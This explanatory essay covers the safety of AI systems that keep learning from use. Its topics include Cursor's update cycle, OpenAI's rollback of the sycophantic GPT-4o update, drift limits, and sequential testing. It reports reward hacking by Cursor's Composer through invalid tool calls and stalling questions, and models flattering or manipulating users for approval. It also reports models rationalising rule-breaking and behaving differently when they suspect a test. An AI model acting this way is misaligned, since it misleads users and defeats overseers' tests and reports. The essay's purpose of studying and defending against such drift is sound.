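Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the manipulation, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

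Later experiments found that stored memory alone can lead a model to seek approval. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent whose weights stayed fixed. Its behaviour was steady until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds produce high ratings and began to offer them too freely. This change followed a single incident, unlike the gradual weakening of refusals under repeated self-training.

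They also gave seven leading models of 2025 invented histories from sales, service, medicine and finance in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. On average, the models followed the shortcut against someone's interests in 71.8% of cases. One model, imitating a medical history in which reassurance had worked, suggested deep breathing to a person who had been shot. None of the models made such mistakes without the histories. Telling them to treat the histories as references reduced the rate to 51.4%. The researchers had written the histories to make the shortcuts tempting, so these figures measure how suggestible the models were rather than how often a real history would mislead them.

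The same incentive can shape written instructions, as in the prompt-optimisation experiment where a model learned to confirm the delusions of trusting users. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 also flattered real users.

Giving each user a separate variant would change this problem without solving it. A shared model has to learn which users reward flattery, but a variant learns from only one user. If she rewards flattery, nearly all of the variant's training will reinforce it. She may be satisfied with the result, so the provider can't count on her to report it.

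### How closely the experiments resemble months of use

Some of this research used small models, but the memory experiments included very large ones, and size didn't reliably protect them. Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights, had the highest failure rate of the three models in *SEABENCH*, at 60.8%, compared with 30.0% for GPT 5.6 Luna. Better training may help more than size does. In the tests with invented histories, GPT-5 made the fewest unsafe choices of the seven models. There is less evidence about how changes to weights affect large models. Most of those experiments used models with between 7 and 14 billion weights, and the goblins are the only example here from a recent frontier model.

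Simulated users are a bigger weakness. They rate every conversation by the same rule, which gives the model a clear pattern to exploit. Real people often leave no rating, change their minds, or discover a week later that the assistant never booked their flight. This noise could slow the learning of bad habits, but it would also slow the learning of good ones. Real people can also grow attached to an assistant over months, which can't happen in a simulated two-message conversation. The simulations are therefore good evidence that optimising for approval is dangerous, but a provider can't use them to estimate how many of its customers an assistant would manipulate.

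Each daily update should do less damage than a one-off fine-tuning run, because a day of real work provides fewer and more varied examples, while a fine-tuning run usually trains on many examples of one kind. But small losses can add up unnoticed. Suppose each nightly update lowered a model's safe rate by 0.05 percentage points. A test with 400 requests couldn't detect one night's drop, because each request counts for 0.25 points. After 180 nights, the rate would have fallen by 9 points. The steady decline over 200 steps of self-training makes this plausible, but the researchers in that experiment didn't add safety examples along the way, which a careful provider would do.

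Evidence said to cover long periods can be weaker still. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated how teams of agents might behave over the equivalent of 3 to 18 months. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in those that had drifted, but these figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, since no agents had worked for that long.

The experiments show that harmful change can happen without a malicious user or harmful training data, and even when the weights are fixed. They can't show how often it happens, which a provider would need to know to decide how much checking is worth paying for. To find out, the provider could give volunteers an assistant that learns for six months and put the same test questions to it and a frozen copy, much as Das and colleagues did over much shorter sequences. The volunteers would have to do their normal work and give whatever feedback they normally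 give, including none.

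## Checking each update before users receive it

A provider that lets a model learn from use can treat every update as a small release, with its own tests and a way to undo it. The work would go roughly in this order:

1. Select the interactions that the model may learn from.
2. Turn them into a training signal, such as a score for each answer.
3. Set a limit on how far the update may change the model.
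4. Train a candidate version.
5. Run the release check, the tests that a candidate must pass before users receive it.
6. Give the candidate to a few users and compare it with the current version.
7. Release it to everyone, or roll back to an earlier checkpoint.

The code editor Cursor is the most complete commercial example of this kind of cycle. Its users share each model, so each update produces one candidate to test instead of thousands.

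### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it, so Cursor doesn't need to ask for ratings to learn which suggestions people accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Cursor Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

In a simplified version of the training signal, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, then:

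expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion gives a higher expected reward than showing nothing only if p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing when p is lower. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

The training method makes an action more likely if it earned a high reward and less likely if it earned a low one. It assumes that the actions came from the version being trained, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to collect fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

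The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). They mainly benefited from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates it. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, and uses those rewards to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the updated model on several sets of tasks, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

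Cursor also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Composer 1.5's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error or number of users, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

The speed helps training because the data comes from nearly the same model that Cursor is updating, but it leaves little time for checks. If Cursor spent a week testing each version, it would have to pause learning or train on data from an outdated version. Jackson and colleagues expect the cycle to slow anyway as agents take on longer tasks, since a user may return only every few hours. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes Composer 2 as a model for such long tasks. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations,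 which would give it more versions to test.

Cursor's model Composer twice learned to raise its reward without doing better work. One case involved tool calls, the short structured instructions an agent writes to use tools. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so a task that ended in one never counted against the model. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

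In the other case, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose a good edit earned one point, a bad edit lost one, and a question earned nothing. Asking a question would then score better on average than making an edit with less than an even chance of success, no matter how many questions Composer had already asked. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

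Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but a programmer who wants working code will object. This argument is persuasive for tricks that annoy people, as both of Composer's did. But a programmer may be happy with code that has a hidden security flaw, and keeping that code would count as a success.

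Cursor's post doesn't mention a safety test or a rollback step. Cursor may have both, but another provider couldn't copy a complete safety procedure from the post. A general assistant would also need more safeguards than a code editor, because its users ask about medicine, money and their private lives.

### Screening what the model learns from

The simplest way to screen data is to remove conversations that break the provider's rules. This wouldn't remove the pharmacists' reasonable questions about lethal doses, and training on them could still make their assistant too willing to discuss poisons.

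Providers could use persona vectors to look for such side effects. A model calculates long lists of intermediate numbers as it processes text. Researchers compare these numbers when the model shows a trait, such as flattery, and when it doesn't. The average difference is a direction called the persona vector. A provider could measure how strongly each training example points in that direction, then remove or inspect the highest-scoring examples.

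Related evidence that such directions matter comes from changing how a model trains rather than from removing examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a method that keeps persona-related directions out of fine-tuning. After two passes through a narrow data set that normally causes wider misbehaviour, the model gave misaligned answers 0.024% of the time, compared with 25.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. With a data set about extreme sports, the rates were 0.0% and 25.9%. Removing the directions from an already misaligned model's answers worked less well, so a provider would do better to act during training than afterwards.

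*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, which penalises changes to selected features inside a model. It suppressed misalignment during one pass through the training data, but the misalignment gradually returned with further passes, even when the penalties were strong. Extending the penalty to newly discovered features kept misalignment lower. A provider whose model learns for months might therefore have to keep searching for features to protect as the model changes.

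Another method selects training examples by their gradients, the changes each example would make to the model's weights. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training on examples with moderate gradients left the model's safety about as resistant to changes in the weights as before. Selecting examples this way avoids measuring that resistance directly during training, which takes a lot of computation because testers must alter the weights in many directions and check the model's safety each time.

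All these methods get less information when examples arrive one at a time. Suppose a screening program gives every example a suspicion score, and the examples in a harmful data set score on average 0.2 standard deviations above normal. Many harmless examples score that high, so a single example with that score doesn't stand out. But the average of 400 independent examples varies only one-twentieth as much as a single score, so the same difference is four standard errors above normal and very easy to detect.

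If a model learns after every conversation, it may have learned from the first 399 of those examples before the last one arrives. The provider could instead review a month's examples together, along with those it had accepted earlier. That would slow the learning and require the provider to keep conversations that some customers want deleted. If many users share one model, the provider would also have to examine each account separately, because one person's contribution would be too small to notice in a batch of billions of tokens.

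Screening is easier when a system stores what it learns as written text. As *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out, a filter can then read what the system has retained as well as what users showed it.

### Mixing in safety examples

A provider can also mix examples from the original safety training into the new training data, a method called safety replay. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested it on several models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The researchers trained each model further on 60,000 samples of educational text about chemistry. This raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded in one test from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples, the share stayed at about 2%.

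That is a large effect for one safety example in every 21. Some of the models were trained in good values from the start of their development. They still scored better on tests of values, but were no better at retaining their refusals.

Replay is less reliable when the new training signal rewards the behaviour that the provider wants to prevent, which chemistry lessons don't do. In the earlier experiment with simulated users' ratings, replay improved scores on standard safety tests but hardly reduced manipulation, so a provider relying on those tests would have thought that it had worked.

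The choice of examples matters for ordinary corrections too. If the pharmacy's provider replayed only refusals to discuss poisons, it might undo what the pharmacists had taught the assistant. The provider would need pairs of similar questions, one that the assistant should answer and one that it should refuse.

### Limiting drift

A drift limit stops an update from moving the model too far from the version that the provider tested. One way to define it is as a cap on the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the released model. For each prompt x, this compares the probabilities that the two versions give to every possible answer y:

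KL(x) = Σ P_new(y|x) × ln[P_new(y|x) ÷ P_released(y|x)]

The sum runs over all answers and is measured in units called nats. It is zero if both versions give every answer the same probability. In practice, a provider would have the new version answer a sample of prompts, calculate how probable each answer is under both versions, and average the logarithms of the ratios. The provider could reject an update that exceeds the cap, or add a penalty for KL divergence to the training objective so that training changes the model less.

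*Objective Matters* (2026) reports that a KL penalty prevented almost all measurable change in personality when researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on school mathematics. They tested for the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. With small and medium amounts of training, most other methods also caused only slight changes, many of them too small to distinguish from chance. The result supports the penalty, but training on mathematics wasn't a hard test of it.

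The weakness of an average is that it can hide a large change in rare situations. Suppose a model's answers shift by 5 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and stay the same on the rest:

average KL = 5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0005 nats

With a shift of 5 nats, a dangerous answer that the released model gave to that prompt 0.7% of the time could become one that the new version gives every time. A service that answers a million prompts a day would then give the dangerous answer about 100 times a day. A change that no user would notice can produce the same average KL divergence of about 0.0005 nats. This would happen if the model had to choose between two equally good words in every answer, and its probability of choosing one of them rose from 50% to 51.6%.

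A provider can reduce this problem by setting separate, stricter limits for sensitive subjects and by capping the largest change on any test prompt as well as the average. Both measures work only for prompts in the sample. A limit also restricts good changes as well as bad ones. If the pharmacy assistant used to refuse all questions about lethal doses, answering a pharmacist correctly would count as a large drift.

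The provider must also compare each version with the released model rather than with the previous night's version. Suppose the probability of one of the two words started at 50% and rose by 1.6 percentage points every night. No nightly change would exceed 0.005 nats, but after 30 nights the probability would be 98%, and the total drift from the released model would be about 0.6 nats.

### Keeping some parts fixed

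A provider can also choose which parts of the system may change, instead of limiting how much the whole model can change. It might let users' corrections alter an adapter or a file of notes, but keep the base weights, the filters and the agent's permissions fixed. If the pharmacy's assistant isn't permitted to send letters without approval, nothing it learns can change that.

Keeping the parts separate also helps the provider find out what caused a change. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves an agent's safety instructions and its library of written skills. Another program analyzes the agent's past failures, picks one component and proposes a limited edit to it. The researchers hold everything else fixed and run the old and new versions on the same tasks. They accept an edit only if the average score rises by at least a set amount and there is no decline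 in safety, ordinary usefulness or quality of execution. Each accepted edit goes into a version history with the evidence for it and the information needed to undo it.

The full method also retrains the model to use the improved instructions. On a test in which web pages or files contained hidden instructions, it reduced the rate of successful attacks on a model with 4 billion weights from 2.37% to 0.79%. On another test, the agent refused 83.83% of harmful requests, up from 28.98%. These results combine the edits with the retraining, so they don't isolate the benefit of changing one component at a time. The system was also learning to be safer, while most users would teach their assistants other things.

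Fixed base weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour, because an adapter can still make the model less likely to refuse a request. The fixed parts protect users best where they limit what the model can do, regardless of what it outputs. A rule is therefore safer when separate software enforces it than when the model learns it in training.

### Repeating character training

The short nightly behaviour training described earlier is a form of character training, which gives a model consistent values and manners. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Jackson and colleagues for a similar protocol. The citation apparently refers to Cursor's post on Composer, but that post describes no character training. The nightly training is therefore still a proposal without a measured effect.

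The closest evidence is discouraging. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, thorough character training and then rewarded it for breaking its rules. One experiment rewarded harmful answers to requests written in a particular form. Halfway through this training, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a copy without character training. By the end, the two models' rates were about equal. When the researchers kept rewarding good character on some of the other prompts, the final rate of harmful answers was 65%. In a separate experiment with programming tasks, continuing those rewards did not reduce cheating.

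Character training also made the model more likely to justify its harmful answers. Before 92% of them, its written reasoning included an argument that its rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the copy. A tester who reads the reasoning might find such excuses more convincing than no explanation.

These rewards were much more consistent than a real user's reactions, and they directly opposed the model's rules. The researchers also mixed the two kinds of training, whereas a nightly course would come after the other training. A repair at the end can help, as it did with the self-teaching model described earlier. But if users' feedback rewards the same bad behaviour every day, it is better to correct the training signal, as Cursor did with Composer.

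### What OpenAI's release check missed

Even a careful release check can miss a fault that users notice within days. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also encouraged users' anger, doubts and impulsive decisions.

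The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company ran four kinds of checks before the full release.

| Check | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions | Generally good | None of the release tests measured sycophancy |
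| Experts trying the model | Some said that it felt slightly off | OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Nothing that stopped the launch | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small group | Users seemed to like the model | The measurements weren't detailed enough to reveal sycophancy |

OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The model's sycophancy also contradicted the company's published rules, but OpenAI had no release test for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section against sycophancy.

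The A/B test failed because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Cursor's measurements are somewhat safer, because code that stays in a project has usually been checked more carefully than a pleasant reply. But they still measure users' satisfaction, so a candidate could pass them and have security flaws that users never notice.

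OpenAI's experience also shows a limit of testing one change at a time. A provider could approve ten updates, each harmless compared with the version before it, and still end up with a harmful combination, so it would also need to run the full release check on the combined result.

After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about honesty, reliability or personality block a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers who know they are testing a model may judge its answers more critically than people who only choose which reply they prefer.

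### Releasing to a few users and rolling back

OpenAI began the wider rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. Late that night the company rewrote the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A provider updating at Cursor's pace could have released nine or ten more versions between Friday and Sunday, each trained on people's reactions to the flattering versions before it.

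To roll back a model that learns from use, the provider would therefore have to restore the old weights and set aside the feedback it collected while the faulty version was running. Otherwise, the next update could teach the restored model the same fault. To identify that feedback, the provider would need a record of which version produced each answer. Cursor's method makes this easier because it trains almost entirely on data from the current version.

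Stored memory needs its own rollback because restoring a model's old weights doesn't remove the notes it has saved. OpenAI found that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. If an assistant saved notes over a weekend praising a user's reckless business plan, those notes would still be there after the old weights were restored. A provider could save and restore the notes and weights together, but the user might then lose a useful reminder from the same weekend. Dated notes would let her delete the praise and keep the reminder.

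Personal variants also change how a provider can test an update before full release. If the whole pharmacy is one customer, the provider can't try the pharmacy's update on a small share of users. It could instead run recent questions through the old and new versions in the background and have a pharmacist compare the answers. It could also use the new version for internal messages for a week before allowing it to draft letters to patients. If the update went wrong, only the pharmacy would need to return to an earlier version, whereas rolling back a shared model would remove what it had learned from all its users.

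## Testing a system that keeps changing

A release check can show whether one update did harm, but the thorough safety tests that labs run before a launch cost too much to repeat after every update. A provider therefore also needs to know how long the results of those tests stay valid.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to a half-life, because the more a system learns, the worse an old test describes it. Suppose a bank's security team spends six months using CodeBot, the essay's example of a coding assistant that learns. Before release, testers found that it refused to write malware and knew little about exploiting software flaws. The team discusses real flaws all day, so CodeBot learns how attacks work. When it refuses a request, someone usually objects that the work is an authorised test, which is nearly always true, and the updates teach it to give way. Although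 nobody has attacked CodeBot, both findings are wrong after six months.

The essay presents such cases as hypothetical, but outsiders already find it hard to match tests to products. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 conference paper, reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers and found that none fully connected a published safety test to the version users receive.

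### State, update rule and trajectory

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a learning system by its internal state, z, which is everything it carries forward, such as weights, notes and the conversation so far. Each interaction changes the state according to an update rule:

new state = U(old state, input, output, feedback)

For example, a member of the security team asks for a program that exploits a flaw in the bank's login page (input). CodeBot refuses (output), and she marks the answer as unhelpful (feedback). The update makes similar refusals slightly less likely.

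The state is far too large to compare directly, and most of its numbers don't correspond to any particular behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise it in a behavioural profile, much as psychologists describe people by their traits. The profile covers capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). The system's trajectory is the way its profile changes over time. CodeBot's profile could include the share of attack exercises it can solve and the share of malware requests it refuses. In an invented example, it might solve 10% of the exercises and refuse 98% of the requests at release, then 25% and 90% after three months, and 45% and 70% after six.

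Some risks don't show up in the profile. CodeBot may have memorised a password, or the bank may have connected it to live servers, where the same skills are more dangerous.

A trajectory is also harder to predict if the system's answers affect what people ask next. As CodeBot gets better at attacks, the team may bring it more of that work, and it would learn more from doing it.

### Simulating months of use

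Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting copies of a system through long simulated use before release. Testers can write the inputs themselves, use simulated users who react to the answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they switch off learning, run capability and safety tests, then let the simulation continue.

CodeBot's provider might simulate six months of use by 40 different security teams, including one with an employee who wants malware for himself, and test each team's copy of CodeBot every two weeks. If no copy became unsafe, the true share that would become unsafe could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 copies, and the result would apply only to teams like the simulated ones.

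Simulating long use is worthwhile even for frozen models, because it can reveal failures that a test would miss if it stopped when the model first refused a request. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often an agent that had refused a dangerous request later carried it out under continued pressure. This happened after 8% of refusals by Claude Opus 4.6 and 47% of refusals by Claude Haiku 4.5.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested assistants with stored memory in much this way. The assistants handled office work for a medical practice, a university registrar and employees of the former energy company Enron. The researchers built up each assistant's memory from a stream of ordinary messages, saved copies of it at several points, and ran the same test requests on every copy. They made the memory read-only during tests so that the tests couldn't change it.

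Counting failures over time would have been misleading. In one Enron mailbox, failures rose even for an assistant without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. The researchers therefore ran each request with and without memory. They attributed a failure to memory only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the assistant had stored.

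The rate of such failures tended to rise as memory grew. In one kind of failure, an assistant answered an outside creditor's question with a figure from internal correspondence. Many of the test requests were chosen because they had caused failures in a pilot run, so the rates don't show how often such failures would happen in an office. But the rate also rose on randomly chosen requests, though it started lower.

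Researchers who study learning agents also limit how often they test. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) freezes agents at a few checkpoints and gives them separate test questions, because testing after every update would take too many resources. It reports the average gain over all checkpoints as well as the final gain, so a bad period in the middle shows up even if the final score is good.

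### Forecasting where a system is heading

Simulated trajectories can also be used to train a predictive monitor, a model that forecasts a deployed system's future profile from its current state and its likely next interactions. One training example would combine CodeBot's state in week 8, its next four weeks of work and its test results in week 12. At the end of month two, the monitor might predict a 30% chance that CodeBot's refusal rate will fall below 90% within a month. The provider could then add safety examples to the next updates before the rate fell that far.

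Forecasts like this need to be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the copies given a 30% chance of crossing the limit should cross it. Testing forty simulated teams every two weeks would provide only 520 two-week intervals for training. A monitor couldn't learn much about a state with billions of numbers from so few examples, so it would probably have to use summaries, such as recent refusal rates and the topics of conversations.

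Existing forecasts cover much shorter periods. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tries to predict when an agent's individually harmless actions will add up to a violation, such as reading a file of passwords and then sending an email. Its agents typically took 2 to 25 steps.

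### Why forecasts might fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that such forecasts may be impossible for some systems. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two copies of CodeBot doubled every week, measuring the starting state twice as accurately would extend a useful forecast by only one week. Changes can also be abrupt, as with the customer-service agent that behaved steadily for 50 rounds and then became too generous after one well-received refund.

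A system may also have several possible end states, which mathematicians call attractors. CodeBot might settle into asking one security team for proof of authorisation before it writes an attack program, but into writing the program at once for another. Each team's approval would reinforce the habit. If CodeBot happened to learn to ask for proof with every simulated team, testers would never see it write the program without asking.

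Both problems are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. If two nearly identical copies end up very different, that shows the system is sensitive to small differences. But however many copies behave well, another might not. An attacker could also look for the unusual inputs that the simulation missed.

It is still unknown how serious these problems are for real assistants. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the messages, they found that what an assistant had stored mattered more than the order in which it arrived. That is encouraging, but their assistants worked through message streams prepared in advance, so an answer couldn't change the next question. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) instead assumes that the order of experience matters, and tests agents on ordered tasks, including some where a rule is later reversed.

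Developers could choose forms of learning that are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest contractive update rules, under which differences between copies shrink over time. One such rule might pull the weights slightly back towards the released version after every update, though this would also make the system gradually forget what it learned earlier. Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates, or use automatic circuit-breakers to pause or undo learning when forecasts become unreliable.

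Pacchiardi and colleagues also reply to three objections. The first is that every general-purpose learning system will turn out to be chaotic or have hidden end states. They answer that only experiments can settle this. The second is that users already build agents too varied for anyone to test in advance. They reply that many of those agents learn too, so the same methods would help. The third is that filters on a system's outputs are enough. They expect filters to miss new abilities or catch them too late, which seems right for CodeBot, since an attack program looks the same whether or not the work is authorised.

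Researchers working on systems that learn narrow tasks test them after every update, and some would have providers do the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately from each user. They are right that providers can't run full safety tests after every update, but a provider with one shared model can run a smaller set each time, as Cursor does in its five-hour cycle.

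### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the released CodeBot gives harmful answers to 1% of a set of risky requests, and the provider wants to notice a rise to 2%. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of prompts needed for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. Smaller changes take far more prompts to detect. A rise from 1% to 1.1% would take about 163,000 prompts per version.

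At 500 tokens each, 2,300 answers come to 1.15 million tokens. Even at Fireworks' lowest rate for shared models, they would cost 23 cents, nearly four times the 6 cents for a nightly adapter update in the earlier example. That covers testing one behaviour and excludes the cost of scoring the answers. Kanan, Mundt and colleagues report in *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era* that researchers at an October 2025 seminar similarly concluded that evaluation can easily cost more than fine-tuning. The researchers suggested smaller test sets that still cover a wide range of abilities.

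The AI researcher Stephanie Chan made the same complaint about cost in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk she gave at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026. She called for tests cheap and fast enough to run often. One candidate is metamorphic testing, which checks that an irrelevant change to a question leaves the answer the same. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and night, even after the laws change. Testers don't need an up-to-date list of correct answers, which helps when a system is supposed to keep learning. Chan warned that nobody had yet applied such methods to continual learning and that they probably wouldn't be enough.

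### Testing every few hours

Frequent tests also produce false alarms. A provider that tests every five hours runs 144 tests in 30 days. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect:

144 × 0.05 ≈ 7 false alarms

Staff who investigate seven false alarms a month may stop taking alarms seriously. The provider could set a stricter threshold of 0.05 ÷ 144, or about 0.035%, for each test. But it would then need about 5,800 prompts per version to keep the same chance of detecting the rise, and it would still miss a small increase that appeared in test after test.

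Sequential testing solves this by adding up evidence from one test to the next. Statisticians explain it as a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, prompt by prompt, that the rate of harmful answers has risen from 1% to 2%:

- after a harmful answer, multiply the money by 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2
- after a harmless answer, multiply it by 0.98 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.99

The provider raises an alarm if the gambler's total reaches $20. If the rate is still 1%, these bets are fair and the gambler makes nothing on average, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the provider checks the total. If the rate has been 2% from the start, the gambler reaches $20 after about 830 prompts on average.

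This simple version is slow to detect a late change, because the gambler loses money while the system is behaving well. After 10,000 prompts without a change, it would take nearly 9,000 more to detect a doubling. The provider can avoid this by splitting the dollar among 144 gamblers and letting a new one start at each test. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that this is sound because averaging several such totals gives another valid total. The provider would then detect a doubling about 2,100 prompts after it happened. With 500 prompts per test, that takes about a day, and the month's tests need 72,000 answers from the updated versions instead of 331,000.

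The example assumes that the provider knows the released model's rate exactly. Richter, He and colleagues avoid this assumption in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024). They give the same prompts to both versions and train a small neural network to bet on the difference. They removed the safety training from three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and tested ten altered versions of each for toxic language. With up to 2,000 answers, the test flagged even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. The test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time when they compared unchanged models with themselves.

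Their method also lets a provider choose how much change to tolerate, which matters for a system that is meant to change. But it can miss a change confined to rare prompts, such as a hidden cue that triggers bad behaviour. It also needs a reliable way to score answers, which doesn't yet exist for behaviours such as deception. If another AI model does the scoring, a change in that model may also trigger an alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses human labels to tell whether the system or the scorer changed.

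### When to repeat the full tests

A provider can run a small test often and use the results to decide when to run a thorough one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests automatically re-evaluating a system whenever it drifts too far from the version that testers examined, though it says methods for setting such limits are immature. A provider could combine several triggers for re-evaluation.

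| Trigger for a full retest | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drift from the released model exceeds a limit | Broad changes in answers | Large changes on rare prompts |
| A sequential test raises an alarm | A rise in a behaviour the provider measures | Behaviours with no test |
| A forecast shows a high risk of crossing a limit | Steady movement in a bad direction | Sudden changes |
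| The system receives new tools or permissions | New ways to misuse existing skills | Changes in the skills themselves |
| The old results pass their expiry date | Anything the full tests cover | Faults that appear soon after a retest |

An expiry date is the only one of these triggers that doesn't require anyone to notice a change. Simulated use could help set the date. If 5% of simulated copies crossed a safety limit by week nine, a provider willing to accept at most that much risk would retest before then. During the retest, it could pause learning and keep serving the last version that passed, so the security team would lose only a few days of improvement.

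*Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a technical report from the team behind the health assistant Kicker, tested a similar default, in which the current version stays in use if no version of an update passes. The trial changed only the assistant's written instructions, and the researchers deliberately proposed risky edits, such as one encouraging the assistant to share mailbox details on request. Their procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts across three models. On one of these models, Qwen3-14B, the assistant broke the rules in 21 of 140 simulated attacks with its original instructions. Adopting the two edits directly would have raised this to 39 with one and 55 with the other.

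The procedure could also repair an update. In a separate experiment, a repair reduced violations by GPT-5.6 Luna from 9 in 84 attacks to none, but a human-written rule did equally well. Zero violations in 84 independent attacks would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5%, and these attacks were not all independent because they included repeated runs of the same cases. The researchers say their procedure gives no statistical guarantee of safety.

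### When a system learns from its own tests

If CodeBot learns from every conversation, it also learns from test conversations. It might become more careful with the kinds of questions testers ask but not with the security team. Chan warns that models could overfit to repeated evaluations in this way. The simplest protection is to test a copy, then delete it along with any notes it made. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' read-only memory served the same purpose.

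Test results can still influence what a model learns if the provider uses them to choose updates. If a provider tries many updates and releases only those that pass the same 500 questions, it will gradually favour updates that happen to do well on those questions. The provider therefore needs some questions that it never uses to choose or repair updates. *Safe Personal RSI* kept 13 of its 28 attacks out of the update process for this reason, although its researchers already knew those attacks from building the test.

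A system could also learn from ordinary work what a test looks like. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI models, writes that frontier models sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test. CodeBot would have unusual opportunities to learn the difference, because a security team runs its own drills. To check for this, the provider could put the same dangerous request in a formal test question and in a hurried message about a broken server. If CodeBot refused only the formal version, its test scores would overstate its safety. This check, a form of metamorphic testing, works only if the hurried message can pass as real work.

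### Checking the mechanisms inside the model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking whether the parts of a model that produce refusals still work after each update. It compares behavioural tests to a driving test for a car that later rebuilds its own engine. An inspector could instead check whether the brakes were still connected. If researchers knew of 50 internal features that produced refusals, they could examine those features after every update instead of testing the model on thousands of prompts. They might also see a mechanism weakening before the model's answers changed.

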